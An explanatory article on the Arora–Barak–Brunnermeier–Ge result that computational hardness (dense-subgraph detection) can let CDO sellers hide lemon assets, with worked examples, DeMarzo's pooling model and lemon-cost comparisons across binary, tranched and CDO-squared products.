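# How computational complexity can hide bad assets in derivatives

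## Pooled securities, lemons and hard problems

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security whose payments come from a pool of mortgages or other debts. CDOs are financial derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on how some other asset performs. Banks sold them in large numbers before the financial crisis of 2007–09, and in most accounts their mispricing played a central role in the crisis. The usual explanation is that buyers relied on faulty models of how mortgages default. In 2009 the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier, all at Princeton University, described a different problem that would remain even if every buyer had the right model.

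A seller who offers many pools at once, and who knows which groups of assets are bad, can concentrate the bad ones in some of the pools, which lowers what the whole portfolio pays. A buyer with unlimited computing power would detect this by studying which assets went into which pool, but a buyer with realistic computing power would not, if a certain problem about random graphs is as hard as computer scientists believe. For such a buyer, pooled securities can increase the cost of the seller's private knowledge, although economists had expected them to reduce it.

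Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge circulated the result in October 2009 as a working paper, *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. Under the same title, they published an extended abstract at a conference in Beijing in January 2010, a simplified account in *Communications of the ACM* in 2011 and a revised working paper in February 2012.

### Pools and tranches

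The 2011 account explains CDOs with a small example. A bank holds 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and the probability of default is 10 percent, so the whole pool is worth $90 million on average. The bank would like the mortgages off its books, but a cautious buyer such as a retirement fund does not want the risk of any single one. The bank therefore divides the pool's payments into two claims, or tranches. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million that the mortgages bring in, and the junior tranche receives whatever is left. (In practice the bank first transfers the assets to a shell company, the special purpose vehicle, which usually issues more than two tranches.)

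The senior tranche falls short only if more than 20 of the 100 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.08 percent. Rating agencies often graded such tranches as being as safe as US Treasury bonds. Arora and colleagues call independence "a big if". In a blog post on their result, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy blames mistaken assumptions about independence for the fall of Lehman Brothers and AIG. Arora and colleagues still assumed independence in their 2009 result, because they wanted to know what could go wrong even if it held.

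Tranching also protects the buyer against what the bank knows. Suppose the bank has a precise estimate of the default rate and the buyer knows only that it lies between 10 and 15 percent. A rate of 15 percent would take $5 million off the expected value of the pool, but only about $150,000 of this would fall on the senior tranche. The junior tranche absorbs the rest. (Arora and colleagues put the chance that the senior tranche pays in full at roughly 99.9 percent even when the default rate is 15 percent. That figure fits a rate of 10 percent; at 15 percent the binomial distribution gives about 93 percent. The point about protection survives the correction.)

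### Lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how a gap in knowledge between seller and buyer affects a market. When he shared the Nobel prize for economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the single most important contribution to its field.

In Arora and colleagues' version, a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, and 20 percent of used cars are lemons, worthless cars that look fine. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay $800. An owner who knows that his car works refuses to sell at that price. Only lemons are then left on offer, and because buyers can work this out, trade stops.

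Akerlof's own model has a continuous range of quality, and the market collapses even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at less than *p*, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner. Buyers value that average car at 3*p*/4, which is below the price whatever *p* is.

Trade can survive if the seller has some other reason to want cash. An owner moving across the country may value his working car at $200 less than the buyer does, so he will accept $800. Arora and colleagues call this $200 the lemon cost of the market. For a portfolio of securities, they define it as the expected payoff without lemons minus the expected payoff when lemons are placed where they hurt the buyer most.

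Car dealers reduce the lemon cost with warranties and repair records, and lenders do it with credit scores and ratings. Pooling and tranching can serve the same purpose. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary that *Communications of the ACM* printed with the 2011 account, gives the example of a seller who has 100 cars, each with a 20 percent chance of being a lemon, and sells the right to use up to 80 of them for about $80,000. The chance that at least 80 of the cars are good is only about 56 percent, but the chance that at least 70 are good is more than 99 percent. A buyer could therefore pay nearly full price for the right to use up to 70 without asking which cars were bad.

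### Signaling with a single pool

Peter DeMarzo, an economist at Stanford, worked out when an informed seller does best to pool and tranche. His *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, first written in 1997 and published in 2005, models a seller who holds many assets. The seller already knows part of each asset's payoff, and nobody can foresee the rest. He would rather have cash now than payments later, and the buyers know he is better informed.

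Pooling alone hurts this seller. If he sells the assets one at a time, he can keep a larger share of the good ones, which buyers take as a sign of quality. He cannot do this with a pool, because it mixes good assets with bad. Tranching can make pooling worthwhile. In a large pool of assets whose remaining risks are independent, the chance variations largely cancel, so the seller can create a senior tranche that is almost free of risk. His private information has little effect on the value of that tranche, so buyers have little reason to discount it. If the remaining risks all move together, the variations do not cancel, and DeMarzo shows that pooling is then a mistake even with tranches.

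The seller can also signal the quality of its mortgages by keeping the junior tranche. Suppose again that a bank has 100 mortgages and buyers know only that the default rate is between 10 and 15 percent. If the bank offers the entire pool, buyers assume the worst and pay $85 million. That price is fair if the true rate is 15 percent but $5 million too low if it is 10 percent. A bank with the 10 percent rate therefore sells the senior tranche for close to $80 million and keeps the junior tranche, which is worth about $10 million. If a bank with the 15 percent rate did the same, it would forgo $5 million in cash to keep a junior tranche worth only about $5.15 million. Any seller who discounts later payments by more than about 3 percent would lose by this, so buyers can treat the retained tranche as evidence that the mortgages are good.

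In Arora and colleagues' summary of the theorem, the lemon cost tends to zero as the number of assets grows. DeMarzo is a little more guarded. In his account, the lemon cost of the senior tranche vanishes in the limit, but the seller still bears a cost from his private knowledge because he has to hold assets he would rather turn into cash. DeMarzo's equilibrium formula gives the exact price buyers will pay for each share the seller offers.

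In DeMarzo's model, the seller puts all the assets into one CDO and controls only where to divide it into tranches. A large bank has too many assets for one CDO, so it sells hundreds or thousands of them and chooses which one each asset goes into. Any evidence of the bank's intentions is then in the whole pattern of assignments, and the buyer has to do a computation to find it.

### Problems that take too long

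*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) defines computational complexity theory as the study of the resources (time, space, randomness) needed to solve computational problems. This section distinguishes methods by how their running time grows with the length *n* of the input. A polynomial-time method takes at most some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*³, while an exponential-time method takes something like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same machine would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Complexity theorists therefore treat polynomial-time computations as the feasible ones. A *bounded buyer* can carry out only polynomial-time computations, and an *unbounded buyer* is an imaginary buyer with no such limit.

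Some problems are easy to make and hard to solve. Anyone can multiply the primes 7,019 and 5,683 to get 39,888,977. Finding the two primes from the product takes longer, and the difficulty rises steeply with the number of digits. Computer scientists believe that factoring an *n*-digit number takes time of roughly exp(*n*^(1/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. A person with pen and paper can multiply two large primes to get a 1,000-digit number that no existing computer could factor in any plausible amount of time. The number could be printed in a paragraph for everyone to read, and still only the person who made it would know its factors.

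Arora and colleagues turn this into a financial product. Their "factoring derivative" is a contract that contains a 1,000-digit integer and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the last digit of one of the integer's factors. With 39,888,977 in place of the long integer, and leaving aside the trivial factors (1 and the number itself), the contract would pay if the rate came to 3 or 9 percent. The maker knows these digits and can price the contract with an ordinary forecast of unemployment. Goldman Sachs, faced with the 1,000-digit version, would have no idea what to pay. Nothing is missing from the contract, and the buyer's model of the economy may be as good as the seller's. (A large quantum computer could factor such numbers. The authors use factoring only as an illustration and see no bearing of quantum computers on the problem behind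 their own result.)

No bank sells factoring derivatives, and a prudent buyer would immediately refuse one. A hard problem matters for finance only if it can be hidden in a product that looks like every other product on the market, and this requires a particular kind of hardness.

P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time method can solve, and NP is the class for which such a method can check a proposed solution. If the best-known conjecture in complexity theory, P ≠ NP, is true, then no polynomial-time method solves the hardest problems in NP on *every* input. This is worst-case hardness, and *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019) points out that it leaves open how hard a randomly chosen input is. The hard inputs may be rare and contrived, in which case a buyer could correctly price almost every portfolio a bank would put together, even if P ≠ NP.

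A seller who wants to hide bad assets needs average-case hardness, meaning that no polynomial-time method does well on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need it too, since a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to break. A problem that is hard on average is also hard in the worst case, but the reverse does not follow, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) explains. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that NP contains hard-on-average problems, and *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) lists this among the major open problems.

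Early readers of the 2009 result confused NP-completeness with average-case hardness. A post by CITP, the Princeton policy center, said that the buyer faces an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in NP. Barak replied in the comments that the assumption concerns average-case hardness. He wrote that it is stronger than P ≠ NP but, if true, makes the problem hard on exactly the instances that arise in the construction. The assumption is also less standard than P ≠ NP. *Technical Perspective* describes the conjecture as plausible but possibly false and calls for computer scientists to study it. The conjecture's exact form depends on the sizes of the pools and of the portfolio.

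### A portfolio as a graph

The problem is about networks, and a portfolio of CDOs can be represented as one. Banks sort similar assets into classes, such as loans made in New Jersey to borrowers within one band of credit scores. In the model, all the assets in a class share a default probability. There are *N* asset classes and *M* products, and each product holds *D* assets, all from different classes. The network has a top row with a point for every product and a bottom row with a point for every class. A line, or edge, joins a product to a class whenever the product's pool contains an asset from that class. This network is a *bipartite graph*, meaning that its points form two sets and every edge runs from one set to the other. Each product has *D* edges, so the graph has *MD* edges in all and each class has *MD*/*N* on average. In the 2009 working paper, the bottom row consisted of single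 assets, each of which could back several products. The later versions used classes instead, so that each asset belongs to only one pool.

Arora and colleagues assume that every sale is public, so the buyer sees the complete graph, but he does not see which points in the bottom row are lemons. Take 1,000 products and 1,000 classes, as in CITP's post, and suppose that each product draws on 100 classes. If the bank has pooled its assets at random, a group of 10 classes and a group of 10 products will typically have about 10 edges between them, of a possible 100. A pair of groups with far more edges than chance would produce is a *dense subgraph*, and it should make the buyer suspicious, because the 10 classes may be lemons that the bank has packed into those 10 products. But the buyer does not know where to look. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 classes out of 1,000, and checking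 them all at a billion a second would take him about eight million years.

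## How a seller plants bad assets in a portfolio of pools

The bank in this example has an easier task than the buyer because it already knows which classes are lemons and can pack them together without searching. It still has to decide how many pools to plant them in and how many lemons to put in each, and the best numbers depend on the terms of the products.

### The model

In the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, by Arora and colleagues, the seller has *N* asset classes of *C* assets each. An asset from a good class pays 1/*C* with probability 1/2 and otherwise defaults, so a good class pays 1/2 on average. An asset from a lemon class always defaults. Assets from different classes default independently.

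The buyer knows all these rules. He also knows that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2*n*, and that all sets of classes of the same size are equally likely to be the lemons. Only the seller knows which classes are lemons. A buyer who cared only about averages would expect *n* of the *N* classes to be lemons, so he would pay (*N* − *n*)/2 for all the assets together.

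The seller divides the assets among *M* products. Each pool holds *D* assets from different classes, so *MD* = *NC*. Each product is a binary CDO, which pays a fixed sum if at most (*D* + *b*)/2 of its assets default and nothing if more do. A pool of good assets has *D*/2 defaults on average, so *b* sets the safety margin.

If *D* = 10,000 and *b* = 3√*D* = 300, the threshold is 5,150 defaults and the fixed sum equals the payments on 4,850 assets. (In general, the sum is *V* = *N*(*D* − *b*)/(2*MD*), which is what (*D* − *b*)/2 assets pay.) Whenever the seller owes this sum, at least 4,850 assets in the pool have paid, so he can cover it and keep the surplus. If 5,151 assets default, he keeps the payments on the other 4,849 and the buyer gets nothing.

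Arora and colleagues require the seller to use all his assets. He cannot hold back the good ones, so the expected payments on the assets are the same whatever he does. His profit is the difference between what the assets pay him and what he pays on the products. He can raise it only by placing the lemons so that the products pay less.

The computer scientist Lipton compares the seller to a card dealer in his blog post on the result, *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009). Anyone who looks through the deck will notice if a dealer has replaced good cards with bad ones, so a skilled cheat leaves the deck as it is and shuffles falsely to put the bad cards where she wants them. The seller of CDOs likewise cheats by choosing where the bad assets go. His portfolio contains the same assets as an honest one, and every buyer can see which classes went into which pool. Arora explained in a comment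 on Lipton's post that the seller has to offer many products because, if there were only one, buyers would assume that he was getting rid of his lemons first.

### How few lemons are enough

In a clean pool, one with no lemons, the number of defaults behaves like the number of heads in *D* tosses of a fair coin. Each toss has a variance of 1/4, so the total has a variance of *D*/4 and a standard deviation of √*D*/2. For 10,000 assets the standard deviation is 50, so the number of defaults will almost always lie within 150 of 5,000.

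The October 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* compares the seller's trick to swinging an election. Suppose 10,000 people vote between two candidates, and 9,900 of them decide by tossing a coin. If the other 100 all vote for the same candidate, she has about an 84 percent chance of winning. With *D* voters, a bloc of about √*D* has this effect.

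Each lemon replaces an asset that would have defaulted half the time, so it adds half a default on average. With *t* lemons in a pool, the average number of defaults rises from *D*/2 to (*D* + *t*)/2, while the standard deviation hardly changes as long as *t* is small compared with *D*. This average is (*t* − *b*)/2 above the threshold of (*D* + *b*)/2, or (*t* − *b*)/√*D* standard deviations. The probability that the product fails is therefore about Φ((*t* − *b*)/√*D*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *x* standard deviations above its mean.

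For a pool of 10,000 assets with *b* = 300, the normal approximation gives these figures:

| Lemons in the pool | Expected defaults | Chance that the product fails | Percentage points gained per 100 lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.13% | – |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2.2% | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5,100 | 15% | 7.6 |
| 300 | 5,150 | 50% | 16.5 |
| 400 | 5,200 | 84% | 21.1 |
| 500 | 5,250 | 98% | 19.6 |
| 600 | 5,300 | 99.9% | 16.6 |

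If 600 of the pool's assets are lemons, the derivative pays only if defaults fall about three standard deviations below the expected number, whereas a derivative on a clean pool fails only if defaults exceed the expected number by three standard deviations. The 600 lemons reduce the average payments on the pool itself by only 6 percent, from the payments of 5,000 assets to those of 4,700. In his comments on CITP's post, Barak compared this kind of payoff to a cliff, because changing a fairly small fraction of the pool is enough to make the derivative fail.

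The lemons do not have to be worthless. According to Arora and colleagues, their results for binary CDOs still hold if good assets are more likely to pay than lemons by some constant margin. But a lemon that defaults 65 percent of the time adds only 0.15 to the expected number of defaults, so the seller needs 2,000 of them to raise that number as much as 600 worthless ones would.

When the seller moves lemons from the other pools into one, buyers lose far more on that pool than they gain on the others. Suppose there are 60 products of 10,000 assets each, with 600 lemons among the assets. If the seller puts 10 lemons in each pool, the expected number of failed products is 0.11, compared with 0.08 if there were no lemons. If he puts all 600 in one pool, the expected number rises to 1.08. Removing the lemons from the other 59 products hardly improves them, because they were already almost certain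 to pay.

### How many lemons to put in each pool

The seller gets the most from each lemon by putting about 400 in a pool rather than 600, as the last column of the table shows. With 1,200 lemons, he could put 600 in each of two pools, and both products would almost certainly fail. If he instead put 400 in each of three pools, the expected number of failures would be about 2.5.

The reason is the S shape of Φ. As the number of lemons *t* in a pool grows, the failure probability rises more and more steeply until *t* reaches *b* (convex), and less and less steeply after that (concave). (The 2012 version of the paper has "concave" and "convex" the wrong way round.) Suppose two pools each contain fewer than *b* lemons. If the seller moves a lemon from the pool with fewer to the pool with more, the second pool's failure probability rises by more than the first's falls. He should keep moving lemons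 until the first pool has none or the second has at least *b*. Beyond *b*, each further lemon adds less to the failure probability than the one before, and at some point he does better to start on a new pool.

Arora and colleagues work out where this point lies in an appendix to the 2012 version. They measure lemons in units of √*D*, so that a pool with *t* lemons has *x* = *t*/√*D*, and they write *a* for *b*/√*D*. The seller has a fixed total to distribute and wants to make the sum of Φ(*x* − *a*) over all the pools as large as possible. A pool with *x* units raises this sum by Φ(*x* − *a*) − Φ(−*a*), so its gain per unit is

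[Φ(*x* − *a*) − Φ(−*a*)] / *x*.

Let *r* be the largest value that this ratio can take. No plan can gain more than *r* times the total number of units. A plan reaches this limit only if every pool has either no lemons or exactly the number that makes the ratio largest. At that number,

Φ(*x* − *a*) − Φ(−*a*) = *x* φ(*x* − *a*),

where φ is the slope of Φ, the familiar bell curve. Geometrically, a straight line drawn from the curve's value at zero lemons just touches the curve at this point.

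No formula gives *x* directly, but a computer can find it instantly. For *b* = 3√*D*, *x* is about 4.1, which means 410 lemons in a pool of 10,000, and the product fails with a probability of about 87 percent. Whatever the size of the pools, the seller's best plan is to leave some of them alone and put the same small multiple of √*D* lemons in each of the rest, because a pool with only half that number would waste lemons.

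In their proofs, Arora and colleagues use *d* = 6√*D* lemons per trapped pool with *b* = 3√*D*, which makes failure nearly certain and simplifies the calculation. In their slides on the result, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora, Barak and colleagues instead take 3√*D* lemons as the level at which tampering begins. In the example this is 300 lemons, enough to make a product fail half the time. The multiple of √*D* affects the constants in the results but not how the loss grows with the size of the market.

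The seller concentrates some of his lemons in a few pools, but only as many as he can hide from a buyer with limited computing power. He distributes the rest as if at random. If he put all his lemons into those few pools, the lemon classes would be missing from every other pool, and even such a buyer might notice.

### The trap as a dense subgraph

The seller first picks *m* of the *M* products at random. In each one, he puts *d* assets from *d* different lemon classes and fills the other *D* − *d* places at random. Then he distributes the remaining assets among the other *M* − *m* products, which end up with slightly fewer lemons than they would have by chance.

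Without the slight shortage in the untouched products, the lemon classes would appear in more pools than the good classes, and a buyer could identify them by counting. The shortage makes each class supply about as many assets as any other, and every product contains *D* assets, so counting the edges at each point of the network does not expose the trap.

At least *md* edges run between the *m* trapped products and the 2*n* lemon classes. If the seller had pooled at random, each product would have drawn about 2*nD*/*N* of its assets from lemon classes, so there would have been only about 2*nmD*/*N* edges between the two groups. The trapped products and lemon classes therefore form a dense subgraph of the network.

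Lemons have to be rare for this to work. If one class in 1,000 is a lemon, a random pool of 10,000 assets contains about 10 lemons, and a trapped pool with 600 has 60 times as many. If lemons were so common that a random pool had 600, almost every product would fail however the seller arranged the lemons. The buyer could then ignore the network, simulate the defaults a few thousand times, and average the payoffs to see that the products were worth very little. In general, *d*/*D* must be much larger than *n*/*N*.

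A pool never takes two assets from the same class, so the seller needs at least 600 lemon classes to put 600 lemons in one pool. If one class in 1,000 is a lemon, there must be at least 600,000 classes in all. The example is useful for its arithmetic but does not resemble any bank's portfolio.

### How an unbounded buyer rules out a trap

An unbounded buyer can look for a trap without knowing which classes are lemons. He goes through every possible group of 2*n* classes, counts how many assets each product takes from the group, and looks at the *m* products with the highest counts. If these products take about *d* assets each, he may have found a trap. If no group gives such a result, the real lemons cannot be concentrated in *m* products, since they are one of the groups he has checked. To catch smaller traps, Arora and colleagues suggest that he also look for concentrations in only *m*/10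 products.

The check is useful only if portfolios from honest sellers pass it, and some clustering always happens by chance. In the earlier portfolio of 1,000 products and 1,000 classes, a group of 10 products and a group of 10 classes had about 10 edges between them on average. But there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ ways to choose such a pair of groups, so in a random portfolio roughly 4 × 10²³ pairs will have at least 50 edges, five times the average. The probability that any pair has at least 75 edges is only about one in a million, so a buyer who finds one can be fairly sure that somebody planted it.

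Theorem 2 in the 2012 version extends this observation to large portfolios of any shape, under two conditions. The number of edges in the trap, *md*, must exceed *n* by a factor that grows as a power of *N*, and the ratio *dN*/(*Dn*) must exceed (*N* + *M*)^*ε* for some positive constant *ε*. A random portfolio then almost certainly contains no group of *m* products and *n* classes with *md* edges between them. The same is true of groups with 2*n* classes, because a factor of two makes no difference in the limit.

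The proof compares the number of places where a trap could be with the probability of finding one in any given place. Fix a group of *m* products and a group of 2*n* classes. Each possible edge between them is present with probability *D*/*N*, so the expected number of edges is *μ* = 2*nmD*/*N*. A trap has *md* edges, which is *dN*/(2*nD*) times as many. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent random quantities strays far above its mean, puts the probability of *md* or more edges at no more than

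(*eμ*/*md*)^(*md*) = (2*enD*/*dN*)^(*md*).

By the second condition, this is roughly (*N* + *M*)^(−*εmd*) or less. (The edges are not quite independent, because each product has exactly *D* of them. But an edge in one place makes an edge elsewhere slightly less likely, so dense groups are even rarer than the bound suggests.)

There are at most (*N* + *M*)^(2*n*+*m*) ways to choose the two groups. The probability that a trap turns up somewhere is no greater than the number of places multiplied by the probability for each place, which gives

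(*N* + *M*)^(2*n* + *m* − *εmd*).

Because *md* is much larger than both *n* and *m*, the exponent is a large negative number, and the probability is close to zero. (The last line of the printed proof omits the *ε*. This does no harm, since *md* exceeds *n* by more than any constant factor.)

The first condition is necessary because every portfolio contains smaller clusters, even when nobody has planted them. Any *m* products, with *d* classes picked from each, have *md* edges to a group of at most *md* classes. A cluster is a sign of planting only if the same classes keep recurring. In the seller's trap, each lemon class appears in *md*/(2*n*) of the trapped products on average, and the first condition ensures that this number is large.

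An unbounded buyer who finds a trap can therefore rule out accident. He will assume that the seller has clustered his lemons and lower his offer, as Arora and colleagues describe in the October 2009 version. If he finds no trap, he knows that the lemons are spread more or less evenly, even though he still cannot identify any of them. The absence of a dense subgraph then signals good faith, much as a retained junior tranche does in DeMarzo's model. A seller who faces such a buyer can exploit only clusters small enough to occur by chance, which involve about *n*/*d* products and cost the buyer little.

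## What the trap costs the buyer, product by product

A buyer's loss from a trap he fails to find depends on the terms of the products. Under some terms he loses far less than the lemons would have cost him if he had bought the assets directly, and under others he loses hundreds of times more.

### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

In the 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora and colleagues write the lemon cost of a portfolio *F* as

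Δ(*F*) = E[payoff of *F* with no lemons] − min E[payoff of *F* with 2*n* lemon classes],

where E stands for the expected value and the minimum runs over every choice of which classes are the lemons. If the buyer simply owned the assets, each lemon class would cost him 1/2, the average payment on a good class. The lemon cost would then be *n* whatever the seller did, so *n* is the benchmark for every product.

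The cost of complexity compares two ways of making a portfolio. Let *R* be random pooling and *P* a method that plants a trap. A bounded buyer cannot distinguish them if every polynomial-time estimate of the payoff comes out almost the same, on average, for portfolios made by *P* as for portfolios made by *R*. The cost of complexity is

max E[Δ(*F*) for *F* made by *P*] − E[Δ(*F*) for *F* made by *R*],

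where the maximum runs over all methods *P* that the buyer cannot distinguish from *R*. Without lemons, a portfolio pays the same on average however the seller pools it, so the first term of Δ cancels. What remains is the difference between the payoffs of random and trapped portfolios when there are 2*n* lemon classes.

### Binary products

A binary CDO with *b* + 3√*D* lemons in its pool almost never pays its fixed sum, *V* = ((*D* − *b*)/2*D*)(*N*/*M*), so a trap of *m* such products costs the buyer almost *mV*. The October 2009 version of the paper gives the extra loss as (1 − 2*p*)*mV*, where *p* is the small probability that a clean product fails, apart from a term that vanishes in large portfolios.

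Arora and colleagues believe a bounded buyer would miss a trap of up to about *n*√(*M*/*N*) products, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since *V* is close to *N*/(2*M*), a trap of that size costs about half of *n*√(*N*/*M*), which can exceed *n* when there are many more classes than products.

Suppose a seller has a million classes of 1,000 assets each and divides them among 100,000 products, so that every pool holds 10,000 assets. One class in 1,000 is a lemon. Then 2*n* is 1,000, and the lemons would cost a direct owner 500 out of a total of 500,000. Let *b* be 400, which makes *V* equal to 4.8. The formula allows a trap of 158 products, and the seller puts 700 lemons in each. If the buyer misses it, he loses about 760, half as much again as a direct owner. (Whether a real buyer would miss a trap of this size depends on the constants that the formula leaves out.)

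The trap uses only 11 percent of the lemon assets, but it costs the buyer more than all the lemons together are supposed to, because the seller keeps the payments on the roughly 4,650 assets in each trapped pool that do not default.

If the seller pools at random instead, each pool gets about 10 lemons. The expected number of failed products rises from 3.2 to 4.8, which costs the buyer about 8. If the lemons were in the worst possible places, chance clusters could add two or three more failures, raising the lemon cost to about 20. Random pooling therefore removes nearly all of the 500, as economists expected.

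This depends on the safety margin. With *b* = 300, the scattered lemons alone would cost about 250, because each pool would be closer to its threshold. Arora and colleagues let *b* grow slightly faster than √*D*, so that in a large portfolio nearly all the lemon cost comes from the chance clusters. These involve about *n*/√*D* products, and multiplying by *N*/*M* gives a lemon cost of *n*·*N*/(*M*√*D*). This is less than *n* as long as *M*√*D* is greater than *N*.

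### Tranched products

Payments on the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO fall gradually once more than (*D* + *b*)/2 assets default, because the buyer still receives the payments on all the others. In the example, a trapped pool has about 5,350 defaults against a threshold of 5,200, so the buyer gets the payments on about 4,650 assets instead of 4,800, a loss of 3 percent. All 158 trapped products together cost the buyer about 24, compared with 760 for the binary versions.

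In general, a trapped binary product loses the payments on about *D*/2 assets, while a trapped senior tranche loses them on a small multiple of √*D*. Tranching therefore divides the lemon cost by about √*D* in both clean and trapped portfolios. The clean cost becomes *n*·*N*/(*MD*) and the trapped cost becomes *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)). Because *MD* = *NC*, where *C* is the number of assets in a class, these equal *n*/*C* and *n*/√*C*. The gap between the two kinds of buyer remains, but both lose less than they would by owning the assets.

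No arrangement of the lemons can push the cost above *n*. When an asset defaults, the senior tranche loses at most the payment on that one asset. Replacing a good asset with a lemon adds a default only half the time, because the good asset would have defaulted anyway the other half. There are 2*nC* lemons, each with a face value of 1/*C*, so the expected loss cannot exceed 2*nC* × 1/2 × 1/*C* = *n*. A binary product has no such limit, because one default at the threshold can cost the buyer the payments on 4,800 assets.

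Economists had expected junior tranches to discourage this kind of cheating, since the seller keeps them and they take the first losses. Arora and colleagues argue that they do not protect the buyer in their setting. The total value of the tranches is fixed, so whatever the seller takes from the senior tranches goes to the junior tranches he owns.

### A second layer of pooling

A CDO-squared is a CDO that pools other CDOs or their tranches. In the binary version, the outer product pays *N*/4 unless at least *T* of the *M* inner products fail. Arora and colleagues set *T* halfway between the expected number of failures in a clean portfolio and the expected number in a trapped one.

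In the example these numbers are about 5 and 162, so *T* is 84. If the inner products fail independently, the number of failures in a clean portfolio has a standard deviation of about 2, so the chance of 84 failures is negligible and the product looks extremely safe. In a trapped portfolio the product is almost certain to fail, and the buyer loses 250,000 because of lemons that would have cost a direct owner 500.

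The trap affects only 0.16 percent of the inner products, but that is enough to move the total across the outer threshold. Diversification makes this worse by keeping the number of failures so close to its average that the seller can set a threshold between the clean and trapped averages and be confident of the outcome on either side. The loss is *N*/4, half the expected payments on all the assets, and does not depend on *n* as long as the trap is large enough.

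How large it has to be depends on whether the inner products fail together. The proof in the 2012 version allows for classes whose fortunes vary, so that one bad class can harm many products at once. The number of failures may then vary by about *MD*/√*N*, and *m* must be much larger than that. The example does not come close to meeting this condition, and works only because its failures are independent. Arora and colleagues illustrate the theorem with *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3 and *m* = *N*^0.7, which do meet it, since *MD*/√*N* is then *N*^0.6. (They also say that all their parameters satisfy *M*√*D* ≫ *N*. These do not, because *M*√*D* is only *N*^0.95. With such sizes a single layer of binary CDOs would not bring the lemon cost below *n* even for an unbounded buyer.)

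A second layer of tranches does not multiply losses, because each loss is passed up at most once. The outer pool consists of the inner senior tranches, and the outer junior tranche absorbs the first *T* of their losses. In the example, the inner senior tranches lose about 24 if there is a trap and almost nothing if there is not, so *T* is about 12. The buyer of the outer senior tranche loses the other 12 if the portfolio is trapped and practically nothing if it is clean. The second layer therefore halves the trapped loss but makes it far larger relative to the clean loss.

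As printed in the 2012 version, this last theorem (Theorem 6) gives the cost of complexity as *n*√(*M*/*N*), which is the number of products in the trap, not an amount of money. The proof and the summary of results both give *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)), which also follows from the argument.

The formulas below omit constant factors, and a zero means the cost tends to zero as the portfolio grows. The figures on the right are for the example.

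| Product | Lemon cost, clean | Lemon cost, trapped | Example, clean | Example, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No derivative | *n* | *n* | 500 | 500 |
| Binary CDO | *n*·*N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) | about 20 | about 760 |
| Tranched CDO | *n*·*N*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) | less than 1 | about 24 |
| Binary CDO-squared | 0 | *N*/4 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | 0 | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) | 0 | about 12 |

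The trapped costs come from one particular way of cheating. Arora and colleagues say that the true figures for tranched CDOs may be higher.

### The buyer's reply

So far the buyer has paid the price of a clean portfolio and received a trapped one. A sensible buyer would soon offer less for every portfolio, because he knows that he cannot find a trap and that a seller with many lemons has a strong incentive to plant one.

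In a simple case from the October 2009 version, half of the sellers have no lemons, and the other half place theirs as harmfully as they can. The buyer pays the lemon-free value minus half the lemon cost. This price overpays sellers with a trap and underpays honest sellers, who can refuse it. If the honest sellers leave, the price falls by the other half of the lemon cost, as in Akerlof's market. Honest sellers have no simple way to prove that their portfolios are clean.

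In their slides on the result, Arora and colleagues consider the objection that sellers cannot cheat in equilibrium because they have reputations to protect. They reply that their claim is only that every equilibrium in a game like DeMarzo's suffers from the lemon problem. Reputation comes from outside that game and could cure any lemon problem, including Akerlof's. They also quote Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

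### What an honest seller loses

DeMarzo's equilibrium formula puts a figure on the honest seller's loss. Let *x* be the expected value of the seller's assets and *f* the expected payoff of the products he makes from them. Only he knows these numbers. He values a dollar of later payments at *δ*, which is less than one. If he sells a fraction *q* of the products at a price of *P*(*q*) for the whole, the result is worth

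*δx* + *q*(*P*(*q*) − *δf*)

to him. The second term is his gain from selling.

Buyers treat a small *q* as a sign of quality, so the price falls as he sells more. He chooses *q* so that selling slightly more would gain him nothing, which means that *P* + *qP*′ = *δf*. In equilibrium the buyers read the signal correctly, so *P* = *f*, and the condition becomes *qP*′ = −(1 − *δ*)*P*. A seller with the worst possible products, worth *f*₀, has no quality to signal and sells everything, so *P*(1) = *f*₀. The solution is

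*P*(*q*) = *f*₀*q*^(−(1−*δ*)), with *q* = (*f*/*f*₀)^(−1/(1−*δ*)).

His gain is then (1 − *δ*)*f*₀(*f*/*f*₀)^(−*δ*/(1−*δ*)). If buyers knew as much as he does, he would sell all his assets at full value and gain (1 − *δ*)*x*. His private knowledge costs him the difference between these two gains.

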